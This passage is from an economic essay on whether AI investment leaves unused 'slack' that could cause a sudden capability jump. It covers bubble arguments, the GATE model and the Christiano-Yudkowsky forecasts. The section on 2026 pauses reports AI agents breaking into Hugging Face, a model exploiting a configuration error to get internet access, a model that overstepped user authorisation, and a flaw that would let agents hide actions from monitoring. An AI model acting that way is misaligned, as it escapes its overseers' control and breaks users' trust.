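A crash in AI could leave cheap computing capacity in the same way. Suppose an hour on an AI chip costs $3, of which 50 cents is for electricity and upkeep. After a crash, an owner with idle chips would accept any price above 50 cents, so a given budget might buy up to six times as much computation. Laboratories whose budgets fell by three quarters could still buy up to 50% more computation than before.

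Unused chips lose value much faster than unused fibre, which can last for decades. If chips' performance for the money doubles every two years, then after a chip has sat idle for four years, new ones will offer four times the performance for the same money. The buildings and power connections would last longer. The risk of a jump would therefore be greatest in the first few years of a chip glut, if someone found a much better method while a lot of fairly new hardware was cheap.

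### Is AI investment a bubble?

Some of the people who gain most from AI spending have called it excessive. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he thought AI was the most important development in a very long time. That October, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called AI an industrial bubble and predicted that society would benefit from the resulting inventions, as it had after earlier bubbles.

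The case for a bubble rests largely on spending commitments that far exceed revenue. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the roughly $20 billion in annual revenue the company then expected. Anthropic's commitments are also very large, and its customers are free to leave. Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. When a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI laboratory that then buys its products, the investor's sales rise without any new demand from the public.

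Reported profits may also be too high. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American subprime mortgages, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of about $17 billion a year. If the chips are worth using for only three years, the expense should be about $33 billion a year.

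The best evidence on the other side is that customers are using what the companies build. After the telecommunications boom, most of the fibre went unused, but in 2026 Anthropic was so short of capacity that it had to restrict its users and rent a rival's data centre. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year and its cash flow turned positive, whereas many of the internet companies of 2000 had no profits. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate that those companies' share prices made sense only if their earnings grew faster than those of some of the fastest-growing companies in history and investors accepted a zero return for decades.

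High use does not prove that demand will last. Many of the laboratories' customers are start-ups that pay with investors' money, and a crash would reduce their spending. Telecommunications companies also reported strong sales before 2001, but some of those sales came from trading capacity with one another.

Much of the disagreement is about future profit margins. Suppose Anthropic is valued at $1.25 trillion, investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, and in five years the company will be worth 25 times its annual profit. If it then keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it will need revenue of about $320 billion, nearly five times its rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is growth of 37 per cent a year, which seems modest after a fourteenfold rise. If competition from cheap models cuts the margin to a tenth, it will need about $800 billion, or growth of 64 per cent a year. Someone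 can therefore expect AI to transform the economy and still think the shares are too expensive, because rivals and customers may get most of the benefit.

Investors could check 3Com's share price because each share included a claim on a known number of another company's shares. No AI company offers such a test, so judging whether its shares are overpriced depends on a theory of what it will earn. Market movements don't show whether AI shares are overpriced either. Technology shares fell sharply in early November 2026, but Anthropic's still rose on their first day of trading two weeks later. That could be a bubble growing stronger after a failed sell-off, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, but sound companies' shares also recover from bad weeks.

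If AI investment is not a bubble, companies are spending roughly what the likely returns justify. The remaining slack should then be mostly in methods that are unproven, hard to profit from or slow to put into use. A fall in share prices would probably be brief and have little effect on where the slack is.

If the AI boom is a bubble, there is unusually little slack now in the kinds of system that investors like, because they are funding even projects that will lose money. Slack would return after a crash, as chips stood idle and laboratories put off training runs they knew how to do but could no longer afford. A company with its own cash, such as Google, would be best placed to use the cheap hardware and might pull well ahead of rivals that depended on investors.

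The answer also affects how much we can learn about Christiano's premises from the past few years. Laboratories have been quick to scale up methods that work, which fits his expectation that profit-seekers use up slack as it appears. But if they paid for this with money from overoptimistic investors, they might be much slower when investors are cautious.

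## Limits on using AI slack that traders do not face

Even a laboratory that can raise all the money it wants may be unable to use the slack it sees, because it has to wait for chips, power and staff, and then for a training run that lasts weeks or months. The Bund arbitrageur, by contrast, can trade within seconds of noticing the price gap, in one pair of contracts or a hundred.

### Chips, memory, power and people

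In November 2026, demand for chips still exceeded supply, even though computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), a running list of the group's findings. Existing factories can sometimes increase output quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, because more of the chips were of a newer type.

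New factories take much longer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI, draws on a study of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020. Builders took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. If a rise in demand surprised chipmakers in January 2027 and they started building at once, the new factories would start production between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

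A single laboratory can get around a shortage of computation by outbidding others, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the industry's capacity is growing. Unless the price of computation is rising steeply, the two companies must be taking a growing share of it. That helps them use slack but leaves less for everyone else, including small teams with untested methods.

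An AI chip also needs fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its whole output for 2026. Newer hardware seems to have eased this bottleneck somewhat. Epoch AI's measure of the capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

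For some companies, power was the tighter limit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company was short of powered buildings to put chips in, not of chips. China is short of advanced chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

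Skilled staff are the hardest input to measure. When companies bid for the same experienced researchers, much of the extra money goes into higher pay. *GATE* assumes that ten times the spending on research buys only about 2.2 times the labour, and that this labour speeds up progress by about 40 per cent. The second figure comes largely from the history of one chess program, Stockfish, so it is a rough guide at best.

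### Why building twice as fast costs more than twice as much

Suppliers who want to expand faster have to pay overtime, outbid one another for scarce machines and put up with waste. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. GATE's formula for the cost of adding computing capacity can be written as:

cost = V × [(1 + ag)^χ − 1] / (χa)

Here V is what the existing stock of chips would cost at ordinary prices, and g is the yearly rate of adding capacity, as a fraction of that stock. The timescale a is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a factory. The exponent χ determines how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI sets it at 4 and treats anything from 3 to 5 as plausible. With a stock worth $100 billion, the formula gives:

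| Capacity added in a year | Cost at ordinary prices | Cost with adjustment costs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the stock | $25 billion | $51 billion |
| 50% of the stock | $50 billion | $188 billion |
| 100% of the stock | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |

Going from 25 to 50 per cent a year multiplies the bill by 3.7, and doubling the pace again multiplies it by 5.3.

The formula probably overstates these costs. It implies that buyers pay about 15 times the ordinary price when growth is 2.6-fold in a year and worn-out chips are also replaced. But AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each in 2026, as they did when Epoch AI built the model. Manufacturers may have kept the premium down by starting to expand years earlier.

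Even with milder costs, investors who all discovered AI on the same day would have to spread their spending over several years. Capability would rise gradually because factories take time to expand, even if investors had ignored every profitable step until then. This supports Christiano's forecast, though for a different reason than his.

Better methods face no such limit. In GATE, better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards, whereas better software improves every chip already installed. A laboratory that finds a better method can therefore use it across all its data centres as soon as it trains its next model. This makes a sudden jump more likely to come from slack in methods than from unspent money.

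### What an ideal planner would spend

Epoch AI built the GATE model partly to work out how much investment the prospect of automation would justify. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital such as factories. More computation lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises output, and the planner reinvests some of the gain in AI. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much computation automating all work would take, and chooses the spending that makes people best off over time.

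Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best level of investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 per cent of world output. The largest AI firms spent around $200 billion in 2024. Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, was to cost $500 billion over four years.

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to the owners of AI if AI could do all of this work. If the owners received the whole sum, they could spend $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by six months and break even.

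Taken literally, this would mean that profit-seekers are leaving nearly all the slack unused. Potlogea and Ho tested two explanations. They first made the planner act as if each dollar of research was only as productive as ten cents, to represent benefits that go to other firms, and the initial investment barely changed. They then added a 50 per cent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. Together, the two changes cut investment only to about 15 per cent of world output.

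The first test probably understates the leakage because it reduces the apparent return on research into chips and software, but not the return on the chips themselves. A laboratory also loses money on its chips if rivals copy its AI model cheaply or competition passes the gains to customers. Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation or special taxes, doubt about the cost of robots, and conformism. They accept that investors may see flaws in the economic model that its makers have missed, but still regard the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

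In its launch post for *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI described the model's immediate jump in spending to 20 per cent of world output as unrealistic and advised readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. The jump occurs partly because GATE allows AI to replace all human labour without robots or other equipment.

Outside economists had more basic objections. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of GATE's default forecast, 23 per cent growth in 2027, at around one in a thousand. They pointed out that output would have to soar in almost every industry, including housing and mining. They also found little justification for the curve that converts computation into automated work, or for the assumption that every pair of tasks is equally easy to substitute, which treats trimming a hedge as no closer a substitute for driving a bus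 than for any other job.

GATE's growth forecast for 2027 depends on $25 trillion of investment in 2025 that never happened, so slow growth in 2027 would not refute the model. But the forecast shows how much investment raises output within two years in GATE, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider that forecast extremely unlikely. If GATE overstates how quickly investment raises output, it also overstates how much investment is worthwhile.

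The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and admired it, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He also noted that a planner's choices can differ from a market's. Firms racing for a monopoly may invest more than a planner would, and they ignore harms such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons. A planner who counted those harms might spend less.

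The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the model in effect ignored AI that works better or faster than people, and he asked whether such AI could speed up the building of chip factories. If it could, adjustment costs would fall just as the rewards for expansion rose, and physical limits would do less to prevent a sudden takeoff.

Wachter and Wachter reverse GATE's calculation by using firms' actual investment to estimate how much AI will add to growth. They take low spending as evidence that investors expect modest returns, whereas Potlogea and Ho treat it as a possible mistake, and spending figures alone can't show which reading is right.

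### A forecast that leaves out profit

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) forecasts how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. It uses many of the same ingredients as GATE, including computation, better methods and AI that speeds up its own development. But Davidson assumes that investment grows faster once enough governments and companies "wake up" to what AI can do, rather than deriving investment from expected profit. In his model, they wake up when AI can automate about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks.

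He acknowledges that leaving out firms' incentives is a significant weakness. He gives the example of AI companies that capture so little of the value they create that they can't raise more than about $5 billion for a training run, even after everyone has recognized AI's potential. Takeoff would then be slower than he forecasts.

Christiano's argument requires competing firms to fund each intermediate AI system. Investors in Davidson's model don't weigh profits, and the planner in GATE has no rivals and doesn't need each step to pay for itself. The planner will spend for years before AI earns much because the final reward is so large. A gradual rise in capability in either model is therefore no evidence that competing firms would fund the intermediate systems.

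### When it pays to wait

A training run gets cheaper each year, while a mispricing doesn't reliably become cheaper to exploit. GATE assumes that each year a dollar buys 27.5 per cent more hardware performance and better methods get 70 per cent more out of each calculation. Together, these improvements divide the cost of a given result by about 2.17 every year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $461 million in a year and $213 million in two.

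Suppose the finished system would earn $400 million a year after running costs and will be obsolete three years from now, regardless of when the laboratory builds it. If the laboratory waits, a rival may immediately build a similar system and take half the earnings, but the rival will stay out if the laboratory builds now.

| When the laboratory builds | Cost | Profit with no rival | Profit if a rival builds during the wait |
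|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| In one year | $461 million | $339 million | −$61 million |
| In two years | $213 million | $187 million | −$13 million |

Without a rival, the laboratory should wait a year, because waiting saves $539 million and loses only $400 million of earnings. Waiting a second year would save only another $248 million, so the laboratory should then build. During the first year, the slack goes unused even though the laboratory knows about it and could afford to exploit it at a profit. With the rival, waiting a year is no longer the best choice, as Christiano would expect.

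The example assumes that costs fall whatever the laboratory does. If everyone waited, fewer people would test new methods or pay for new chips, and costs would fall more slowly. Waiting works best for a small firm that can rely on larger ones to keep spending.

Falling costs also weaken Christiano's claim that if a run costing $X is worthwhile, a run costing $X/2 was worthwhile six months earlier. At GATE's rates, a dollar bought about a third less computation six months earlier, after adjusting for better methods, so the earlier run would have had only about 34 per cent of the later one's computation. The earlier system might still have been profitable, but the later one would improve on it by more than the halved budget suggests.

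Companies have a similar reason not to stockpile chips. GATE assumes that existing computing capacity shrinks by 30 per cent a year as chips fail or become obsolete, so a company that bought $1 billion of chips and left them idle for a year would waste nearly $300 million. A company is therefore likely to have large numbers of idle chips only when something interrupts its plans.

### The pauses of 2026

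One such interruption is a developer's decision to pause its own work. In August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the software-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

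In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off.

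OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Traders accept restrictions too. Many bond funds may hold only bonds that a rating agency considers safe, so the manager has to sell a downgraded bond even if he thinks it has become a bargain. A hedge fund without this rule can buy it. OpenAI's pauses similarly left its rivals free to use any visible slack. Slack could build up during the pauses only if it depended on OpenAI's secrets or if rivals also chose not to use it.

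A legal ban can stop everyone at once. In September 2008, American regulators banned short selling in the shares of hundreds of financial companies for about three weeks. AI law has mostly been milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which shouldn't delay a training run much. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but only in the European market, so the developer could still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

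### What happens when a pause ends

Prices can adjust within minutes after regulators lift a ban on short selling, but after a pause in training, a laboratory still has to do the training. The amount of slack available to it then depends on which activities continued during the pause.

Suppose every laboratory stops training large models, but chips keep arriving and researchers keep improving methods. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and methods improve by 70 per cent a year, the computation available for a large run, adjusted for better methods, grows about 4.4-fold a year. It would be about 5 per cent higher after a pause of 11 days, about twice as high after six months, and more than four times as high after a year. If laboratories also stopped buying chips and looking for better methods, the pause would mostly delay progress.

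Christiano accepts that slack built up through restraint could lead to a fast takeoff once people abandon that restraint. Competition could make the takeoff more abrupt, because each laboratory would want to use the slack before its rivals did. On this view, a long pause leads to one large step instead of several smaller ones, each of which people could have studied.

A shelved model isn't slack, because the laboratory has already built it, but it can also cause a sudden change. Davidson distinguishes the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its effects on the world. If regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy and then ease over several decades, its effects will arrive slowly, however quickly its capabilities grew. In his extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a hostile AI takes power by force.

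People who expect a jump after a pause assume that the stored capability is ready to use. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation, and more chips would not have solved that problem. If nobody yet knows how to make a more powerful model behave, a useful version of that model isn't slack. Progress after the pause would then depend on how quickly researchers solved the safety problems. OpenAI had not clearly solved its own by October. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

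Safety problems make a model hard to sell, but this gives less protection against a jump than it may seem to. A careless or desperate developer can still train the model and use it. And if one discovery made many powerful systems safe to use, they would all become available at once.

OpenAI's next release showed no obvious jump in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The fall in cost is large for ten weeks, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the model produces fewer tokens, so at least some of the saving probably comes from shorter answers. Epoch AI tried the new model and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on its own work tasks, and neither met the standard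 it expects of an employee.

An 11-day pause was too short to test either view. At the rates above, the slack that accumulated would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between successive models, and OpenAI's rivals were free to keep training during the pause.

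## How long visible AI slack has lasted

Testing whether profit-seekers use up slack requires an opportunity that outsiders could see on a known date, followed by several years of records. The best candidate dates from May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model about ten times as large as any before it. Christiano's September 2021 forecasts about programming tools and the chipmaker Nvidia are also now old enough to check.

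### A hundredfold increase that took years

GPT-3's results suggested that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that big companies could already afford to build much larger ones. GPT-3's computation had cost an estimated $5 million, and he guessed that its staff had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. Jones thought such companies could easily pay $1 billion for a hundredfold increase, and he expected GPT-3 to trigger projects of that size within months.

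In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen also thought the cost was small. He estimated that a model with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training computation (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020, published a year later | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
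| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

The figure for GPT-3 comes from Branwen. The figures for the next three models come from the 6 × N × D rule, and the last three are Epoch AI's estimates. The table stops in 2025 because the leading developers now rarely disclose how much computation they use for training.

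According to Jones, the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months before GPT-3. At that pace, it would have reached a hundred times GPT-3's level in 23 months, even if GPT-3 had not prompted anyone to scale up. But 23 months after GPT-3, the largest run in the table had used only eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Developers did not publicly pass the hundredfold mark until December 2023.

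Jones conceded after nine months that much less had happened than he had feared. He had assumed that other people had reacted to GPT-3 about as strongly as he had, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed that companies could spend far more, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he expected.

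Rivals matched GPT-3 itself much sooner. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the first better model, Gopher, to seven months after GPT-3. Outside researchers could first obtain an equally good model in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B.

In October 2020, Branwen pointed out that no other developer had published a comparable model even a tenth the size of GPT-3. He took this as a sign that other developers didn't believe in scaling. DeepMind had Gopher about two months later but did not disclose it for a year. An outsider judging by published models would therefore have overestimated how long rivals left slack unused.

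### Why the richest laboratories waited

Branwen thought that Google's two AI labs at the time, DeepMind and Google Brain, had the hardware, money and staff to overtake OpenAI but lacked the conviction. In his account, Google Brain preferred work it could soon put into products. DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by working out the parts of the brain one at a time, and believed its staff and private code would keep competitors away. OpenAI could not win that kind of contest, so it had little to lose by betting on an idea its rivals dismissed.

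Conviction mattered because the evidence told a company what a larger model would cost but not what it would be worth. Branwen used a published formula that predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from the computation used to train it:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. Increasing C a hundredfold would lower the loss to about 1.39, and a thousandfold to 1.24. Branwen asked what new abilities a loss of 1.24 would bring, but he didn't know and knew of nobody who did.

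The formula itself might not have held. The research behind it, the best published at the time, predicted that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's total. An executive who approved Jones's hundredfold project would have been committing to about 36 times the predicted breakdown point. A commenter on Jones's post also argued that developers would run short of text before they ran short of computing power.

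Google may have faced a more ordinary obstacle, its internal marketplace for computing resources. Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an automated summary of an interview with David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and then Google, attributes Google's difficulties to this marketplace. A laboratory that splits its chips among many teams can own plenty of them and still struggle to assemble enough for one very large run.

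Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, says the main obstacle was instead access to enough computation. The two explanations are compatible because they apply to different organisations. Google had the chips but used them for other things, while most universities and small companies could not have paid for the training run. Cottier's *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* found that only well-funded companies and partnerships had built models like GPT-3, even though replicating it had become much cheaper within two years.

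Lack of capital explains little of the delay at the richest companies. The cost of information explains more, because a company could learn what a hundredfold increase would bring only by paying for most of it. But that doesn't explain the delay in taking smaller steps. A run three times the size of GPT-3 would have cost about $15 million and stayed close to the range the formula covered, but nobody published one until PaLM.

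### Whether the growth was gradual

In the table, the computation used in the largest runs doubled about every six months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and no developer made the hundredfold leap in a single step. That pace matches Christiano's claim that someone would have spent half as much six months earlier, although he meant money, and chips became cheaper over those years. Waiting was also partly sensible, because hardware was improving and DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed in 2022 that a giant run planned in 2020 would have used its computation badly.

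Yudkowsky can point to the years before GPT-3. By Branwen's figures, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. DeepMind could therefore have afforded a language model half as expensive years before GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI, a poorer company, took the step instead because a few people there believed in it. If they had worked elsewhere, the slack might have lasted much longer, and a richer company might have used it in a larger step.

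GPT-3's abilities were also less predictable than its loss. It could often learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request, which Branwen says nobody had predicted. Yudkowsky asked in Christiano and colleagues whether any measure of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 captured the change people felt. Christiano replied that OpenAI had spent a hundred times more, and that GPT-3 was still "really dumb".

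Both are partly right. Developers increased computation fairly steadily after 2020, as Christiano's forecast requires. But they did not act as soon as the opportunity existed, so hesitation and slow supply may explain the steadiness as much as competition does.

### Coding assistants

Christiano's forecast about programming tools concerned Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code. Codex was a few weeks old when he and Yudkowsky discussed it in September 2021, and Christiano thought it was not yet useful. He suggested that its revenue might quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

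He reasoned that a model becomes more useful with each doubling in size or each year of research, so whether the world sees a jump in value depends on when someone builds the first version of a product. If developers start while the product is still poor, as he thought they had with Codex, its value rises gradually.

Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet on any outcome except the one Christiano described. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some line, because only a big jump would surprise him. They never agreed on terms.

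GitHub began charging for Copilot, an assistant originally built on Codex, in June 2022. The last column below shows the maximum under Christiano's forecast if the starting point was $10 million in 2022. The Copilot revenues are based on the assumption that every subscriber paid the basic $10 a month, and the other revenues are rates the companies announced.

| Date | Product | Paying subscribers | Yearly revenue rate | Christiano's forecast |
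|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GitHub Copilot | 1 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| November 2025 | Cursor | – | $1 billion | $80 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | – | $1 billion | $80 million |
| January 2026 | GitHub Copilot | 4.7 million | $560 million | $160 million |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | – | $2.5 billion | $160 million |

The forecast was far too low. By early 2026, less than a year after its general release, Claude Code alone was earning about 16 times the forecast figure. Adding the products' revenues together would count some money twice, because Cursor pays Anthropic and other developers for the models it uses.

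Christiano's growth rate looks more accurate if we follow only Copilot, whose subscriptions grew 4.7-fold in 27 months, doubling about every 12 months as he had suggested. He was wrong about Copilot's starting point, since by October 2023 it was already earning six times what his forecast allowed. But newer products overtook Copilot, and in early 2026 Copilot and Claude Code together earned about 25 times what Copilot had in October 2023, which is a doubling about every six months.

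A gradualist would say this is still the kind of progress Christiano expected. Programmers used and paid for several generations of weaker tools before the powerful ones arrived, and investors funded each generation. An opponent would answer that most of the money came suddenly in 2025 and 2026, in amounts that were hard to predict from the early tools. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated industry like this one. He gets limited credit, though, since he had also said that stagnation wouldn't surprise him much.

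Steady technical progress can produce a rush like this. By 2023, people had built loops in which a language model wrote a program, ran it, read the error messages and tried again. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 8 per cent of such tasks, which makes it a novelty. Raising that accuracy to 99 per cent lets it finish about 61 per cent, which many companies would pay for.

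This also means that most of the later revenue was not slack in 2021 or 2023. Anyone who tried Codex could see that better assistants would be valuable, but nobody could have built Claude Code from the models of the time. The visible slack was the revenue that better software around existing models could have captured. Its size is unknown, and start-ups were trying to capture it within months. The main cause of delay was unreliable models rather than the obstacles that traders face.

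### Nvidia's markup

Christiano's other forecast was about the price of computation. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that Google's AI chips were about as good as Nvidia's, perhaps slightly worse, but that Nvidia's lead let it charge ten times what its chips cost. He thought the lead had survived because Nvidia had sold few chips outside gaming, so rivals had little to gain by catching up. As the market grew, he expected competition to erode the markup and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI.

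Jones had complained about the same markup a year earlier. He said Nvidia's cloud contracts made computation about ten times as expensive as it needed to be.

A tenfold markup would mean a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 90 per cent. Nvidia reports an average margin for all its products, including cheaper gaming chips, so the markup on AI chips is probably higher than the table shows.

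| Financial year ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Price divided by production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $26.9 billion | 64.9% | 2.8 |
| January 2023 | $27.0 billion | 56.9% | 2.3 |
| January 2024 | $60.9 billion | 72.7% | 3.7 |
| January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 71.1% | 3.5 |

The average markup fell in the first full year after the forecast and then rose well above its old level while revenue grew eightfold. The dip at the end came partly from a $4.5 billion charge for chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China.

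Nvidia's shares did even better than its margin. Christiano had offered to compare Nvidia with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Over the next year his view seemed right, as Nvidia's shares fell by about two fifths and TSMC's by about a third. But by the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were worth more than eight times their September 2021 price, and TSMC's about two and a half times. A trader who shorted $100 of Nvidia and bought $100 of TSMC in September 2021 would have lost nearly $600.

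Christiano had taken less risk by moving most of his Nvidia holding into other semiconductor companies, so his mistake cost him potential gains rather than his capital. He had lost the same bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70 per cent and his other semiconductor shares rose 50 per cent. He said this made him like the bet even more for the next year. Yudkowsky warned that a comparison between two shares is noisy, and that TSMC's shares would fall if China invaded Taiwan.

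### A profit that others cannot take

Nvidia's record seems to be strong evidence against the idea that competition quickly uses up visible gains. Nvidia was still collecting its markup after four years, even though everyone in the industry knew about it, the profits had grown enormous, and some of the world's richest companies wanted them.

Nvidia's markup was never AI slack. To take that profit, a rival had to design a competitive chip, persuade programmers to give up the software they had used with Nvidia's chips since 2007, and find a factory with room to make the new chip. Some of the necessary knowledge was secret. When the whole industry is short of chips, even a good rival product may sell out without forcing Nvidia to cut its prices.

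Free slack lasts because people who could act on it don't, unlike a protected profit, which others can't take or can take only after years of work. A laboratory that wanted a model three times the size of GPT-3 in 2020 didn't need anyone's permission or any secret from OpenAI, so the delay in building one is much better evidence of profit-seekers' willingness to act than the persistence of a protected profit.

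Christiano could reply that competition was working, but slowly. Google kept improving its chips, and Anthropic became one of its largest customers for them. High margins also gave Nvidia a reason to expand supply, which gave the world far more computation. Christiano's opponents could say that this slowness is the problem with his forecast of a smooth takeoff. If one company can stay ahead for years in a closely watched market, another might do the same in AI itself, and its owners could then decide when to use a large advance.

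Protection also affects how much slack others can use. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on Nvidia chips that cost $250 million to make. If Nvidia charged twice the production cost instead of four times, the same money would buy twice as many chips. Noticing that the chips are overpriced doesn't let the laboratory buy more of them, so the extra chips aren't slack for it. Google can avoid part of the markup by using its own chips, so it can gain some capability that an equally rich rival can't.

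### The slack that nobody counts

A reader who believed Jones in July 2020 could have bought Nvidia shares instead of building anything, since Jones had noted that several projects at the hundredfold scale could use up the company's supply of chips. By the end of 2025 the shares had risen about eighteenfold, even though his dates were much too early. This is weak evidence that investors had ignored a huge visible gain, because Nvidia comes to mind as an example only in hindsight. Intel also sold chips to data centres, and its shares were worth less at the end of 2025 than when Jones wrote.

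The same problem affects any attempt to measure how long slack lasts. People can date the end of an opportunity only after someone has used it, so the ones that remain unused drop out of the average. Suppose many opportunities appear on one day, and each has the same chance of being used in any year. Let L be the average time that they truly last, and let T be the number of years until a historian looks back. The average among the opportunities that people have used by then is:

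L − T / (e^(T/L) − 1)

For a historian who looks back after six years, this gives:

| True average life | Share used within six years | Average life the historian finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 95% | 1.7 years |
| 10 years | 45% | 2.7 years |
| 50 years | 11% | 2.9 years |

The historian would get almost the same answer whether slack typically lasts ten years or fifty. So even if every known opportunity lasted two or three years, the industry could still be leaving most opportunities unexploited.

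Other selection effects may instead make slack seem to last longer than it does, because writers remember long delays and dramatic jumps better than routine improvements. In Christiano and colleagues, each side suspected the other of this sort of error. Yudkowsky suggested that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. Christiano answered that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and that almost nothing resembled the jump Yudkowsky expected from AI.

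The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of case. Christiano first judged AlphaGo in stones, a traditional unit of strength in Go. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and the early AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years before, so it was close to the trend. Yudkowsky objected that someone could search through the past for a unit that made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. GPT-3 raises the same difficulty because its loss followed the trend but its size jumped tenfold.

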